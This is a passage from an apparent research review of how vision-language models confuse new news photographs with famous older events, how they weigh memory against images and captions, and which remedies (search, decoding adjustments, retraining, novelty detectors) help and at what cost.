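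A third explanation applies even if the model estimates the odds correctly. If training rewards a confident answer more than "I don't know", a model may state its best guess as fact. Suppose the caption favors the new march by only 20 to 1. The old march then has a 58% probability, which should leave the model unsure, but a model trained to guess would still name the old march.

The explanations lead to different predictions:

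| Explanation | The closest look-alike is obscure | The prompt points out that the event may be newer than the training data | The prompt invites "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old memory is too strong | Far fewer errors | Little change | Little change |
| Unseen events get too little weight | Another old event, or a denial | Far fewer errors | Little change |
| Training rewards a confident answer | A confident guess anyway | A guess, perhaps an invented new event | Far fewer errors |

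Strong memory of an earlier event could explain why Grok and Le Chat both said the Gaza photographs were from Yemen. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT denied Nicolás Maduro's capture, since ChatGPT named no earlier event. That denial, and Gemini's treatment of news from 2026 as a simulation, look more like a failure to consider that something new could have happened.

Models have some ability to detect that something is unfamiliar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals for whether a model recognizes a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Changing those signals affected whether a chat model refused to answer. But an uncaptioned photograph doesn't contain an unfamiliar name, and a scene that resembles a famous one may register as familiar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that errors based on a real association looked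 much like correct recall inside the model. So a model that can detect when a name is unfamiliar might still fail to detect when an event is.

The evidence on trained guessing is thinner. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a test that helps separate it from missing knowledge. They ask a question in many wordings and settings, including one with an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. If any version produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge and misapplied it. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. They list events after the training cutoff as one cause.

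If an event happened after the model's training cutoff and the prompt gives no useful context, rewording the question can't produce the right name. The best possible result is an answer that expresses doubt. If inviting the model to say "I don't know" often produced such an answer, that would support the guessing explanation. It wouldn't show that rewards had caused the guessing, because Kim and colleagues tested finished models and didn't vary their training.

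Later training can change how much a model relies on remembered answers. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Afterwards, Qwen3 chose the remembered answer 12.7 percentage points less often, but the standard assistant version of Ministral 3 chose it 20.9 points more often. Frequency in the original training data can't explain these opposite shifts, so developers' later choices must matter too. The researchers measured only the choice between a remembered answer and a supplied one, not whether a model guesses instead of saying that it doesn't know.

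## How do models resolve conflicts between memory and images?

Unlike a news report, a photograph usually doesn't name the event it shows, so a model has to recognize the event before it can recall anything about it, and it can make a mistake at either step.

### Failing to see and failing to know

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated failures to recognize what a picture shows from failures to recall facts about it in four open vision-language models. One model failed to recognize a picture of Mukden Palace, which is in the Chinese city of Shenyang. It placed the building in Beijing, and when the researchers asked whether it was Mukden Palace, the model answered that it was the Forbidden City. When shown a pale tussock moth, the model recognized the species but recalled its native range incorrectly, giving it as the East Coast of North America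 instead of Europe and Asia.

In the palace error, the model named a more famous place that resembles the one in the picture. This looks a lot like anchoring, but with a building instead of an event.

The researchers sorted errors with three questions:

1. Does the picture show Mukden Palace? They also asked about three other things of the same kind. A model passed only if it said yes to the right name and no to the other three.
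2. What is the answer to the original question, such as the year in which the actor in the picture was born?
3. If that answer was wrong, what is the answer when the question includes the name ("What year was Tom Cruise born?")?

The table gives the range across the four models.

| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognize the subject | 9–23% | 6–26% |
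| Recognized it, but gave the right fact only when told the name | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Recognized it, but got the fact wrong either way | 37–38% | 51–64% |
| Answered correctly | 35% at best | 21% at best |

More of these models' errors therefore came from missing knowledge than from misreading the image. The scores are low partly because the researchers removed every question that any of the four models could answer when given a blank white picture, which excluded the questions that were easiest to guess.

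The second row of the table matters most for photographs, because there the model had stored the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. Vo and colleagues cite two earlier studies that offer an explanation. When a name appears in text, a model's early layers add facts about it, but when the model has to identify the name from a picture, it does so only in later layers, after those that would have added the facts. A model might therefore have stored facts that rule out a look-alike event and still fail to use them when processing a photograph, although no one has tested this with events.

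A model that would have said yes to both palaces could still pass the recognition check, because the three wrong names are random and would seldom include the Forbidden City. The check also can't be applied directly to events after the model's training cutoff. The model won't have seen such an event's name, so it would probably fail whether it found the scene unfamiliar or mistook it for something famous.

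### Blue strawberries and a wolf that howls at the sun

A model may recognize the subject of a picture that contradicts what it has learned. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models with two questions about each of 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry.

When asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models gave the color in the picture at least 86% of the time. The question "What color is a strawberry usually?" tests memory instead. The models answered it correctly more than 90% of the time when the picture showed a red strawberry, but their accuracy fell to between 18% and 56% when it showed a blue one, because they reported the color in the picture. This is the reverse of anchoring, since the picture overrode memory even when the question was about memory.

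The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that let it answer from memory despite the picture, using only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly. The answer from memory depended on 2.5–4.8% of the attention heads, mostly in the second half of the layers. Switching those heads off changed 68–96% of the answers from memory to the color in the picture, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the picture. The models seem to give the visible color by default and to rely on a few late heads to give the usual color.

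Those questions specified which source the models should use. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) did not specify a source in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*. They paired unusual pictures with the start of a sentence, such as a picture of a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, the model LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" got 26%. Across 436 pictures, LLaVA still favored the ordinary word 27% of the time, and Gemma 3 12B did so 24% of the time on a nearly identical set.

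LLaVA went back to relying on memory when the researchers removed the image patches that received the most attention from the heads favoring the picture. Removing 10–30% of the patches made it return to the ordinary word much more often, and the rate eventually leveled off at around 80%. Removing random patches had very little effect. In a picture of a surgical scene, the important patches showed the oranges on the operating table.

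So in these cases, the models' answers followed the image rather than memory when the image showed a specific object that anyone could point to. News photographs often contain no such object. Nothing in the photograph of Mariam Dawwas rules out Yemen the way a sun rules out a moon. The police video from London did show a statue that could reveal the location, but only to a viewer who knew where the statue stands.

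Models are more likely to answer from memory when the unusual detail in an image is less obvious. For *Insight Over Sight?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) generated 374 pictures of possible but unlikely scenes, such as a waitress signing a bill in a kitchen, and tested nine models on them. A typical mistake was to say the waitress was washing dishes. The models relied too much on memory in about 20% of queries, and more often for actions than for places.

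Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a memorization ratio of 43.6% on yes-or-no questions and a much lower ratio on open questions. I doubt that memory overriding the image explains all of the 43.6%. A question like "Is the waitress in the kitchen signing a bill?" describes something unusual, and a model that tends to reject unusual claims will answer no regardless of what the image shows.

A model can also answer wrongly after picking up the right detail from the image. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that the visual information was clearly present inside the models even when their answers followed the usual association. In the InternVL2 family, the color in the picture outscored the expected color at the last layer in 58% of cases for a model with 8 billion weights and 87% for one with 26 billion, so the larger model was better at using the visual information it had picked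 up.

### When a caption contradicts the picture

People usually send a photograph with some text attached. MMKC-Bench, which Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, adds false text to pictures of well-known things. The researchers had a language model list famous people, buildings and other subjects, and they collected pictures from Google and descriptions from Wikipedia. A language model then wrote false versions of the descriptions, and people checked the results. The test has 1,573 items and 3,381 images, with three kinds of false text:

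- Wrong name (757 items): the text calls the Empire State Building the Eiffel Tower.
- Wrong fact (669 items): the text says that Elon Musk, who was born in 1971, was born in 1974.
- Wrong meaning (147 items): the text describes an "OK" gesture as a sign of rejection.

Each model answered a question without the false text and then again with it. For open questions, the table shows how often the second answer repeated the first and how often it followed the text. The remaining answers did neither.

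| Model | Wrong name: kept / followed text | Wrong fact: kept / followed text | Wrong meaning: kept / followed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66% / 20% | 26% / 62% | 13% / 48% |
| InternVL3-8B | 60% / 19% | 27% / 53% | 27% / 15% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% / 2% | 36% / 47% | 45% / 5% |

On average, all three models kept their original answer more often than they followed the text, and the same was true on multiple-choice questions. Jia and colleagues conclude that vision-language models favor their memory over outside evidence, unlike text models. They suggest this is because developers train vision-language models mostly on single pictures with captions, which gives them little practice at weighing several sources. In a later version of the study, Jia, Du and colleagues added Gemini 2.5 Pro and reached the same conclusion.

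I think the results support a narrower conclusion, that much of the models' apparent preference for memory may come from what they see in the picture. When the text wrongly calls a building the Eiffel Tower, both the picture and memory contradict it. When the text gives the wrong birth year for Musk, only memory contradicts it, because a picture of him doesn't show when he was born. With wrong facts of this kind, all three models followed the text more often than they kept their answer, though the split was close to even on multiple-choice questions.

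Adding a second false text that disagreed with the first also made models less likely to keep their original answers. On open questions, Qwen then followed one of the texts 50% of the time and kept its original answer 38% of the time. InternVL3 followed one of the texts 54% of the time and kept its original answer 30% of the time. GPT-4o mini still mostly kept its original answer.

Larger Qwen models kept their original answers more often than smaller ones. This may reflect better judgment rather than stubbornness, since the texts were always false. The choice would be harder if the text were true and the model's memory out of date, as when Grok contradicted the Metropolitan Police's accurate caption. MMKC-Bench gives models higher scores for resisting captions, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a model would accept a correct one.

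The researchers also asked the models directly whether a text contained a conflict. Average accuracy was 75–79%, where guessing would give 50%. But InternVL3-8B detected only 44% of the wrong names, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected only 51% of the wrong facts.

### The same passage as text and as a picture

Outside evidence can also come in a picture, such as a screenshot of a news article. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested whether a passage influences a model as much in a picture as in plain text.

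They asked 13 models each question five times without any passage and kept it only if all five answers agreed. The model then received a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as a picture of the same words in black on white. Some passages came from the answer-substitution experiment of 2021 and others from the coherent passages that Xie and colleagues had used. The researchers counted a model as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer three times out of three. They summarized the difference as

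gap = 100 × (*P* − *T*) / (*P* + *T*)

where *P* is how often the model followed the picture and *T* how often it followed the text.

Earlier studies had found that vision-language models rely more on text than on pictures. In this study, nine of the 13 models followed the picture more often than the text on each set of questions. Most of the differences were small. The largest, a gap of 43, was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the coherent passages. The published figures imply that it followed the picture about 53% of the time and the text about 21%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were about 41% and 30%.

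Small open models followed the passages far more readily. Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, were also tested in MMKC-Bench. They followed contradicting passages in roughly 65–95% of cases here, depending on the questions and the format, but followed false text in only 30–41% of cases in MMKC-Bench. The obvious difference between the studies, though not the only one, is that a picture of a passage contains nothing that supports the model's memory.

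Lee and colleagues then gave the models two passages with different answers, one as text and one as a picture. Many open models favored whichever passage came last. On the coherent passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of −69 (favoring the text) when the text came last and +74 (favoring the picture) when the picture came last. Swapping the order reversed the overall preference of eight models on one set of questions and six on the other. In either order, Claude favored the picture and the LLaVA models favored the text.

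Some of this depends on how software prepares a picture before the model processes it. Cutting up Qwen's pictures the way LLaVA does moved Qwen's gap on one test from about +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. The reverse change had little effect on LLaVA.

So there is no general answer to whether models rely more on text or images. In a chatbot conversation with a caption, a screenshot and search results, their order could affect which event the model names. However, the study used pictures of written passages and no photographs, and a photograph of a crowd doesn't contain an explicit claim as a passage does.

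### Conflicts during long reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a conflict more chances to appear. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, gave three open models problems that each contained exactly one conflict, either between picture and memory, picture and text, or memory and text.

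A conflict in a problem needn't affect the reasoning, because the model may never use one of the two facts. The researchers therefore had a language model mark the places where the reasoning relied on incompatible facts. Of about 7,500 pieces of reasoning, 78–90% contained at least one such place, depending on the model. (They designed the problems to cause trouble, so this isn't an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.)

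In two of the models, conflicts between picture and memory surfaced least often, in about 60% and 64% of cases, compared with 86–88% for conflicts between memory and text. In the third model, every kind of conflict surfaced about 90% of the time. When a conflict doesn't surface, the reasoning can read smoothly even though it relies entirely on one source. We can't tell from the counts whether that source was the picture or memory.

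The researchers also trained a probe to detect conflicts from the models' internal numbers. The probe was good at distinguishing conflicts between memory and text from other kinds of conflict. But in the breakdown by conflict type, it missed 67% of the words in passages where the image and memory conflicted.

They found it far easier to steer a model further toward the source it already favored than toward the other one. If this holds for events, a model that leans toward an old event will be hard to steer toward the new one. More reasoning may not help either. Liu and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step made them rely more on memory and often led to contradictory conclusions or refusals.

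Jia, Lee, Tang and their colleagues agree that a model can detect a conflict without resolving it reliably. They seem to disagree about how strong memory is, but they tested different kinds of pictures. In MMKC-Bench the picture often supported memory, in the screenshot test it repeated the passage, and in Tang's picture-against-memory problems it contradicted what the model knew. A photograph that leads a model to anchor on a past event fits both that event and the new one about equally well, and none of these experiments used a picture like that.

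### Can models tell when a photograph is from?

In *Seeing Time*, Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026) asked models about dates using real photographs, which brings their test closer to the news cases. They collected 2,077 photographs from Wikimedia Commons and removed those with a visible year, such as a banner reading "Beijing 2008", and those that could come from almost any decade. The 1,028 they kept date from 1952 to 2025 and show subjects including World Cups, political summits, earthquakes and electronic products.

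Ten models had to name the year of each photograph. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Exact year | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6% | 1.9 years |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5% | 2.2 years |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 3.6 years |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 13.4% | 12.4 years |

Someone who answered 2012 every time would be off by 9.9 years on average. Nine of the ten models beat that easily, while InternVL3.5-8B did worse. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, so these scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

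The photographs are public and many show famous events, so a model may have been trained on the same pictures. It could get the year right by recognizing the picture, recognizing the event, or working out the date from clothes and cars.

The researchers also asked a smaller Qwen3 model to rate its confidence in each date from 0 to 100. Answers with higher confidence were more accurate, but even at 95–99 the year was exactly right only 58% of the time. If the model could detect when a scene was too recent for it, its confidence should drop, but it averaged 90.8 for the 121 photographs from 2022 to 2025, compared with about 87 for those from 1992 to 2021. However, the researchers don't report accuracy by period or say which photographs came after the model's cutoff.

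### Gray photographs look old

A second test in *Seeing Time* checked whether models judge a photograph's age by superficial features. The models received two photographs of the same general type and had to identify the earlier one. Each of 1,200 pairs appeared in three versions with the same content: both photographs in color, only the earlier one in gray, and only the later one in gray.

| Model | Both in color | Earlier one gray | Later one gray |
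|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 86.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.8% | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 90.6% | 24.9% |

GPT-5.2 scored 86.3% when the older photograph was gray and 56.8% when the newer one was gray, where chance is 50%. The second score was 20 points lower than its score on the color pairs. InternVL3.5-8B picked the gray photograph as the older one about three times in four, even when it was the newer one. The bias was weakest for electronics, where a phone's design indicates when it was made, and much stronger for sports and politics.

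Five of the open models also received a prompt that told them to consider whether they would give the same answer if the colors were swapped. The average accuracy gap between pairs where grayness was helpful and pairs where it was misleading shrank from 48.5 points to 27.5. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap shrank only because accuracy fell from 87% to 72% when grayness was helpful, while accuracy stayed at about 56% when it was misleading. InternVL3.5-8B did improve on the misleading pairs, from 25% to 43%, but this is still below chance.

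This bias makes models date photographs earlier but doesn't favor any particular event. It could still make an old event seem more plausible. A grainy or washed-out news photograph might get an earlier date for the same reason, though the researchers tested only the removal of color.

### Matching a picture to a year

In a third test, the models read about an event and chose which of four photographs was from the same year. None of the photographs showed the event itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 84.3% right and GPT-5.2 got 49.7%, while the open models averaged 28.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

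A model can identify an image correctly and still fail because it misremembers a fact. In one example, a model recognized a photograph of England's 1966 World Cup. The text was about Jean-Bédel Bokassa's coup in the Central African Republic, which took place on January 1, 1966, but the model remembered the coup as happening in 1976, so it rejected the right photograph.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models on dating 887 Chinese artifacts. In one case, a model assigned a blue-and-white porcelain pot from the Qing dynasty to the earlier Ming dynasty, explaining that this kind of decoration peaked under the early Ming. The researchers think the model fell back on the most famous period when it couldn't make out the finer details. This is only one example, but the error resembles those in the news cases, with the model mistaking a period rather than an event.

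### How close do these tests come to anchoring?

Each of these tests lacks at least one of the three things needed to show that a model has anchored on a past event: a new event that the model can't know from training, a picture compatible with an older event, and an answer that names the older event.

| Test | Is the right answer missing from training? | What does a wrong answer reveal? |
|---|---|---|
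| Failing to see or to know | No, except where the model lacks the fact | Which step failed, but seldom what the model thought it saw |
| Recolored objects and odd scenes | Yes, the model has to look | The usual color, object or action |
| MMKC-Bench | No, the subjects are famous | Whether the model followed the false text |
| Screenshots of passages | Sometimes | Whether the model kept its remembered answer |
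| *Seeing Time* | Not for most photographs | A year, with no event attached |

*Seeing Time* uses the most closely related material, but its scores can't distinguish anchoring from a bad guess. Suppose a model dates a photograph of the 2016 Olympic opening ceremony to 2012. It may have mistaken Rio de Janeiro for London, judged from the clothes and cameras that the picture was from the early 2010s, or chosen a year near the middle of the range. The error is four years in each case.

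A correct year can also hide the mistake, because a model that confuses two marches from 2025 would still be scored as correct on the date. The Mukden Palace example is more informative than either kind of score because the model's response included its identification of the scene.

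## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

The easiest remedy for a developer is to add something to the context, because this leaves the model itself unchanged.

### Supplying the date and running a search

A model given today's date can work out how much time has passed since its training data ended, though the date doesn't identify any event. Adding a date helped in Hossain and colleagues' test on office-holders, where the newer name was already in the models' training data. It may help less with events after the cutoff, because van Adrichem and colleagues' test and Gemini's reasoning both suggest that a model can state the date it is given without fully treating it as true. None of these experiments checked whether a date stops a model from giving a new photograph an old event's name.

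A search can find reports of the new event, but chatbots don't always run one. The Tow Center explains why in its CJR account of ChatGPT's denial of the Maduro raid. Live searches use a lot of computing power and keep users waiting, so companies don't run one for every question. An automated routing system triggers searches based on signals in the question and its context. Companies don't disclose how these systems work, and a system may wrongly classify a question as answerable from training data alone.

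This makes the problem partly circular. To identify a question that needs a search, the system has to detect that something may have happened since its training data ended, and failing to detect this is what leads it to deny events in the first place. A question about the capture of a president can seem to rest on a false premise, and a photograph that resembles a famous one can seem to need no checking. A fixed rule, such as searching for every question about a news photograph, would avoid this but make answers slower and more expensive. CJR holds the companies responsible because they advertise up-to-date search, and it calls a failure to search on a simple question about current events "a product defect".

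### Selecting the evidence

Even when a chatbot does search, the benefit varies. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact had given each claim. They were scored with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts each rating equally, so a model can't do well just by choosing the most common one.

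Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reason before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini 2.0 models scored lower with search. The GPT models cited at least one web page in 59–72% of their answers. The Gemini models almost never did, which suggests that they found little or used little of what they found.

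In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the researchers then selected the evidence themselves. They had GPT-3.5 summarize more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles and gave the models the summaries that best matched each claim. This raised scores by 233% on average. The best setup scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. I think this goes too far, because every summary came with PolitiFact's verdict. The matching summary was among the top six 98% of the time, so a model could do well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict.

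The researchers also acknowledge that the study didn't test breaking news. In the first hours after an event, there may be no fact-check to select. Most of the major errors in Full Fact's trial came at that stage.

### Favoring words that the context supports

If the right evidence is already in the context, a developer can try to make the model use it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a method called context-aware decoding, which needs no retraining. For each word of the answer, the model calculates the probabilities of the possible next words twice, once with the context and once without it. The method then favors the words that the context made more likely:

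score of a word = *P* × (*P* / *Q*)^α

Here *P* is the word's probability with the context, *Q* is its probability without it, and α sets the strength of the adjustment, with 0 meaning no adjustment. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the new probabilities.

In the researchers' example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model LLaMA still outputs "Two" when asked how many there have been. The table uses invented probabilities and an α of 1 to show how the method could correct this.

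| | "Two" | "Three" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the document | 90% | 10% |
| Probability with the document | 60% | 40% |
| Score | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 |
| New probability | 20% | 80% |

The document made "Three" four times as likely as before. That alone didn't make it the more likely answer, but the method gives extra weight to the increase.

The experiments on conflicts used only altered facts and altered proverbs, not real events missing from the model's memory, such as Argentina's third win. On passages altered by Longpre and colleagues, LLaMA-30B followed the passage in 37.7% of its answers with the method, up from 9.6% without it. The method also helped models complete proverbs with unusual endings, such as "Better late than early".

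With photographs, the method could backfire. Suppose that a model considers Yemen and Gaza equally likely before it sees a picture, and that the picture raises Yemen to 60% because it resembles a famous photograph from there. If the developer treats the picture as the context, the method raises Yemen further, to 69%, because it amplifies the picture's effect. To favor the right answer, the developer would have to include the picture in both calculations and leave only the caption or search results out of the second. Without a caption or search results, the two calculations would be the same and the method would have no effect.

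It can also do harm when there is no conflict to resolve. In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with several alternatives, including their own method, DCRD. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Ordinary trivia questions | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 88.6% | 47.2% |
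| Context-aware decoding | 55.8% | 56.0% |
| AdaCAD | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DCRD | 88.0% | 65.3% |

Context-aware decoding gained 9 points on the altered passages but lost 33 on the ordinary questions. AdaCAD avoids most of that loss by adjusting α according to how much the context changes the probabilities. DCRD first predicts whether there is a conflict, based on how the model divides its attention between the context and its own answer so far. If it predicts no conflict, the model answers as usual.

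Shi and colleagues had found little sign of this drawback. On a set of unaltered questions, their method raised LLaMA-30B's score from 23.8% to 34.0%, and only the FLAN-T5 models, which already scored above 80%, got slightly worse. The method may do more harm to models that already answer well from a passage. If so, it would harm today's models more than those of 2023.

### Running the model twice

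JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", adjusts a model's attention heads instead of its final probabilities. Li and colleagues designed it to cope with heads whose role changes from prompt to prompt. It works as follows:

1. Using four example prompts, scale each head's output up or down and measure how this changes the probability of the desired answer.
2. Keep a small number of heads, such as five, that help on average and do no harm under any type of conflict.
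3. Run the model normally on the user's prompt and save the outputs of those heads.
4. Run it again, adding scaled copies of the saved outputs to strengthen some heads and weaken others.

The first run is necessary because changing an early head also changes what later heads receive, which can reverse the later heads' effect. In one test, switching off the three most useful heads in a single run raised the probability of the desired answer from 3% to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 14%. The saved outputs are a more reliable guide because they come from a run with no changes.

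The researchers tested JuICE on 11 datasets and six small open models with different architectures. On five of the datasets, models scored well by following the context. The table shows average accuracy on those five datasets for three of the models.

| Model | No adjustment | Context-aware decoding | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 45.0% | 51.1% | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 41.4% | 66.6% |
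| Llama 3 8B | 43.4% | 51.2% | 66.8% |

Much of JuICE's advantage came from proverbs with changed endings, where Llama 3 improved from 24.5% to 75.4%. On altered passages, which are more like news reports, JuICE brought Llama 3 to 35.3%, about the same as the 34.7% from context-aware decoding. But Llama 2 benefited much more from JuICE on those passages, reaching 49.5% compared with 29.8%.

On the other six datasets, the model had to do the opposite and recall a fact, such as a country's capital, despite a false statement in the prompt. When the false statement was a coherent paragraph, Gemma 2B gave the true answer 0.2% of the time without JuICE and 73.4% with it.

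JuICE can push a model toward either source, but someone has to decide which one to trust. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) similarly criticizes existing methods in general for favoring one source and being unable to adjust the balance. None of the 11 datasets tests whether a model can identify a new event, and none uses pictures.

### Changing the training

A developer can also train a model on examples in which the context contradicts its memory and the correct answer follows the context. FLAN-T5 gives a rough idea of how much training might help. In Shi and colleagues' test, the largest FLAN-T5 model followed the altered passages 73.0% of the time without any special decoding, compared with 9.6% for LLaMA-30B. FLAN-T5 had been trained on the unaltered versions of these questions, but the two models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole gap to this training.

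Zhou and colleagues, who developed DCRD, object that training on conflicts works only for particular tasks and often harms a model's general abilities, but their experiments don't test this. A more basic problem is that if the passage is right in every training example, the model may learn to follow every passage, even a false one. The training examples would also need to include false reports, and questions about the older event, whose facts are still true.

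A second approach is to teach the model about the new events directly. In Zheng and colleagues' test with invented events, this worked better than putting the facts in the prompt, but it made two of the three models less likely to decline questions they couldn't answer.

In *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried this with real pictures. They collected about 28,500 images from news articles, YouTube videos and scientific papers that appeared between April 2024 and May 2025, and used most of them to train two small versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The models learned the new material in a single pass through the data. Training also raised a score on a broad test of knowledge by about 4 points. But accuracy on a test of visual perception fell from 65.8% to 58.2%, and there was a decline under every training setup the researchers tried.

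The researchers tested what the models had learned by rewording questions from the training data. The results show that a model can learn about particular events, but not that it becomes better at recognizing when an event is new to it. A developer would also have to keep repeating the training as new events occur.

Developers can also train a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer. Fu and colleagues didn't test such training, but they compared how often finished models declined. They tested the models without search, asking two questions about each of 1,500 images they had kept out of the training set. The table shows three of the 12 models.

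| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 31.6% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.2% | 21.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.4% | 63.6% | 24.0% |

Gemma gave almost three times as many wrong answers as Claude and slightly fewer correct ones. A model can therefore decline far more often than another without giving fewer correct answers. The scores don't show how many of the wrong answers named an older event. Declining leaves the user without an answer, so it works best when it triggers a search.

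### Detecting unfamiliar input

Models are often bad at detecting gaps in their knowledge, so another option is to have a separate program do this. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) describes a small trial of this idea with a vision-language model.

The system stores what users have taught it. A detector compares each new question or picture with the closest match in the store and converts the similarity into a surprise score. Material the system has been taught typically scores about 0.14, and new material about 1. If the score is below 0.35, the model gives a confident answer. Between 0.35 and 0.65, it offers a tentative identification. Above 0.65, it describes only what is visible, labels the subject as new and prompts the user to explain it.

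Mouchon compared the detector with the model's own confidence over eight rounds, each with 15 subjects the system had been taught and 15 it hadn't. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new subject gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored 0.966. The model's stated confidence scored 0.618, and the probability it assigned to "yes, I know" scored 0.292, worse than guessing. The model was at least as confident about invented subjects as about real ones.

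This doesn't show that the detector could recognize a new event, because "new" in this system means absent from the store rather than after the training cutoff. The main comparison also seems to have used written questions, since the score came from the part of the system that matches text.

To use the detector for news, a developer would have to fill the store with past events from a model's training data. The surprise score is based on resemblance, so a photograph that looks like one of those events would score low. The detector might flag a scene unlike anything in the store, but it could easily score the photograph of Mariam Dawwas as familiar. A detector for anchoring would have to pick out the differences between two similar scenes, which this trial didn't test.

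### Searching with the picture itself

A reverse image search avoids some of these problems because it can find the page where a photograph first appeared. Fu and colleagues compared it with an ordinary text search using the 500 news images in their test. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 correctly answered basic questions, such as who or what a picture showed.

| GPT-4.1 | All basic questions | Questions about the event |
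|---|---|---|
| No search | 27.0% | 15.2% |
| Text search | 25.0% | 13.6% |
| Search that includes images | 42.0% | 33.1% |

Text search didn't help, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the news images fell from 28.0% to 17.6% when it was used. A likely reason is that the model had to search with its own description of the picture, which was also a problem in the Tow Center's photo test.

This is the closest any of these remedies came to a test on new events in pictures, since most of the images were newer than GPT-4.1's training data, which ended in June 2024. But the way the researchers chose questions exaggerates the benefit. They kept only questions that a person could answer within 10 minutes using a web browser and reverse image search, and removed those that half of a group of four models, including GPT-4.1, could already answer.

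Even with image search, GPT-4.1 got two-thirds of the event questions wrong or left them unanswered. Reverse image search can't help with a photograph that isn't online yet. A matching picture may also come with a false story, as it did in Full Fact's test of Google Lens.

### The cost of trusting the context

Many of these remedies make a model rely more on its context, which helps only if the context is true. In the earlier odds example, a trusted caption made the new march the more likely answer, but a false caption would have shifted the odds just as much.

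Suppose a model accepts 60% of captions, whether true or false, and a remedy raises this to 90%. The table shows the results for 100 captioned photographs.

| | Judged correctly before | Judged correctly after | False captions believed before | False captions believed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 true captions, 20 false | 56 | 74 | 12 | 18 |
| 50 true captions, 50 false | 50 | 50 | 30 | 45 |

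When most captions are true, the remedy improves overall accuracy, but the model also wrongly accepts more recirculated images. When half the captions are false, the remedy does not change overall accuracy. A developer who tests it only on true captions would see accuracy rise from 60% to 90% and miss the added errors on recirculated images.

No study here measures this trade-off directly, but audits of how chatbots handle false news claims give some indication. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims spreading online. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares results from August 2024 and August 2025. The table adds the July 2025 result from the company's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). For the two August audits, the last column is 100% minus the other two.

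| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Declined to answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Between the two Augusts, chatbots stopped declining to answer questions. They repeated almost twice as many falsehoods, but also corrected more. Their accuracy on the questions they answered fell, with the share of false answers rising from 26% to 35%, though the questions they had previously declined may have been harder.

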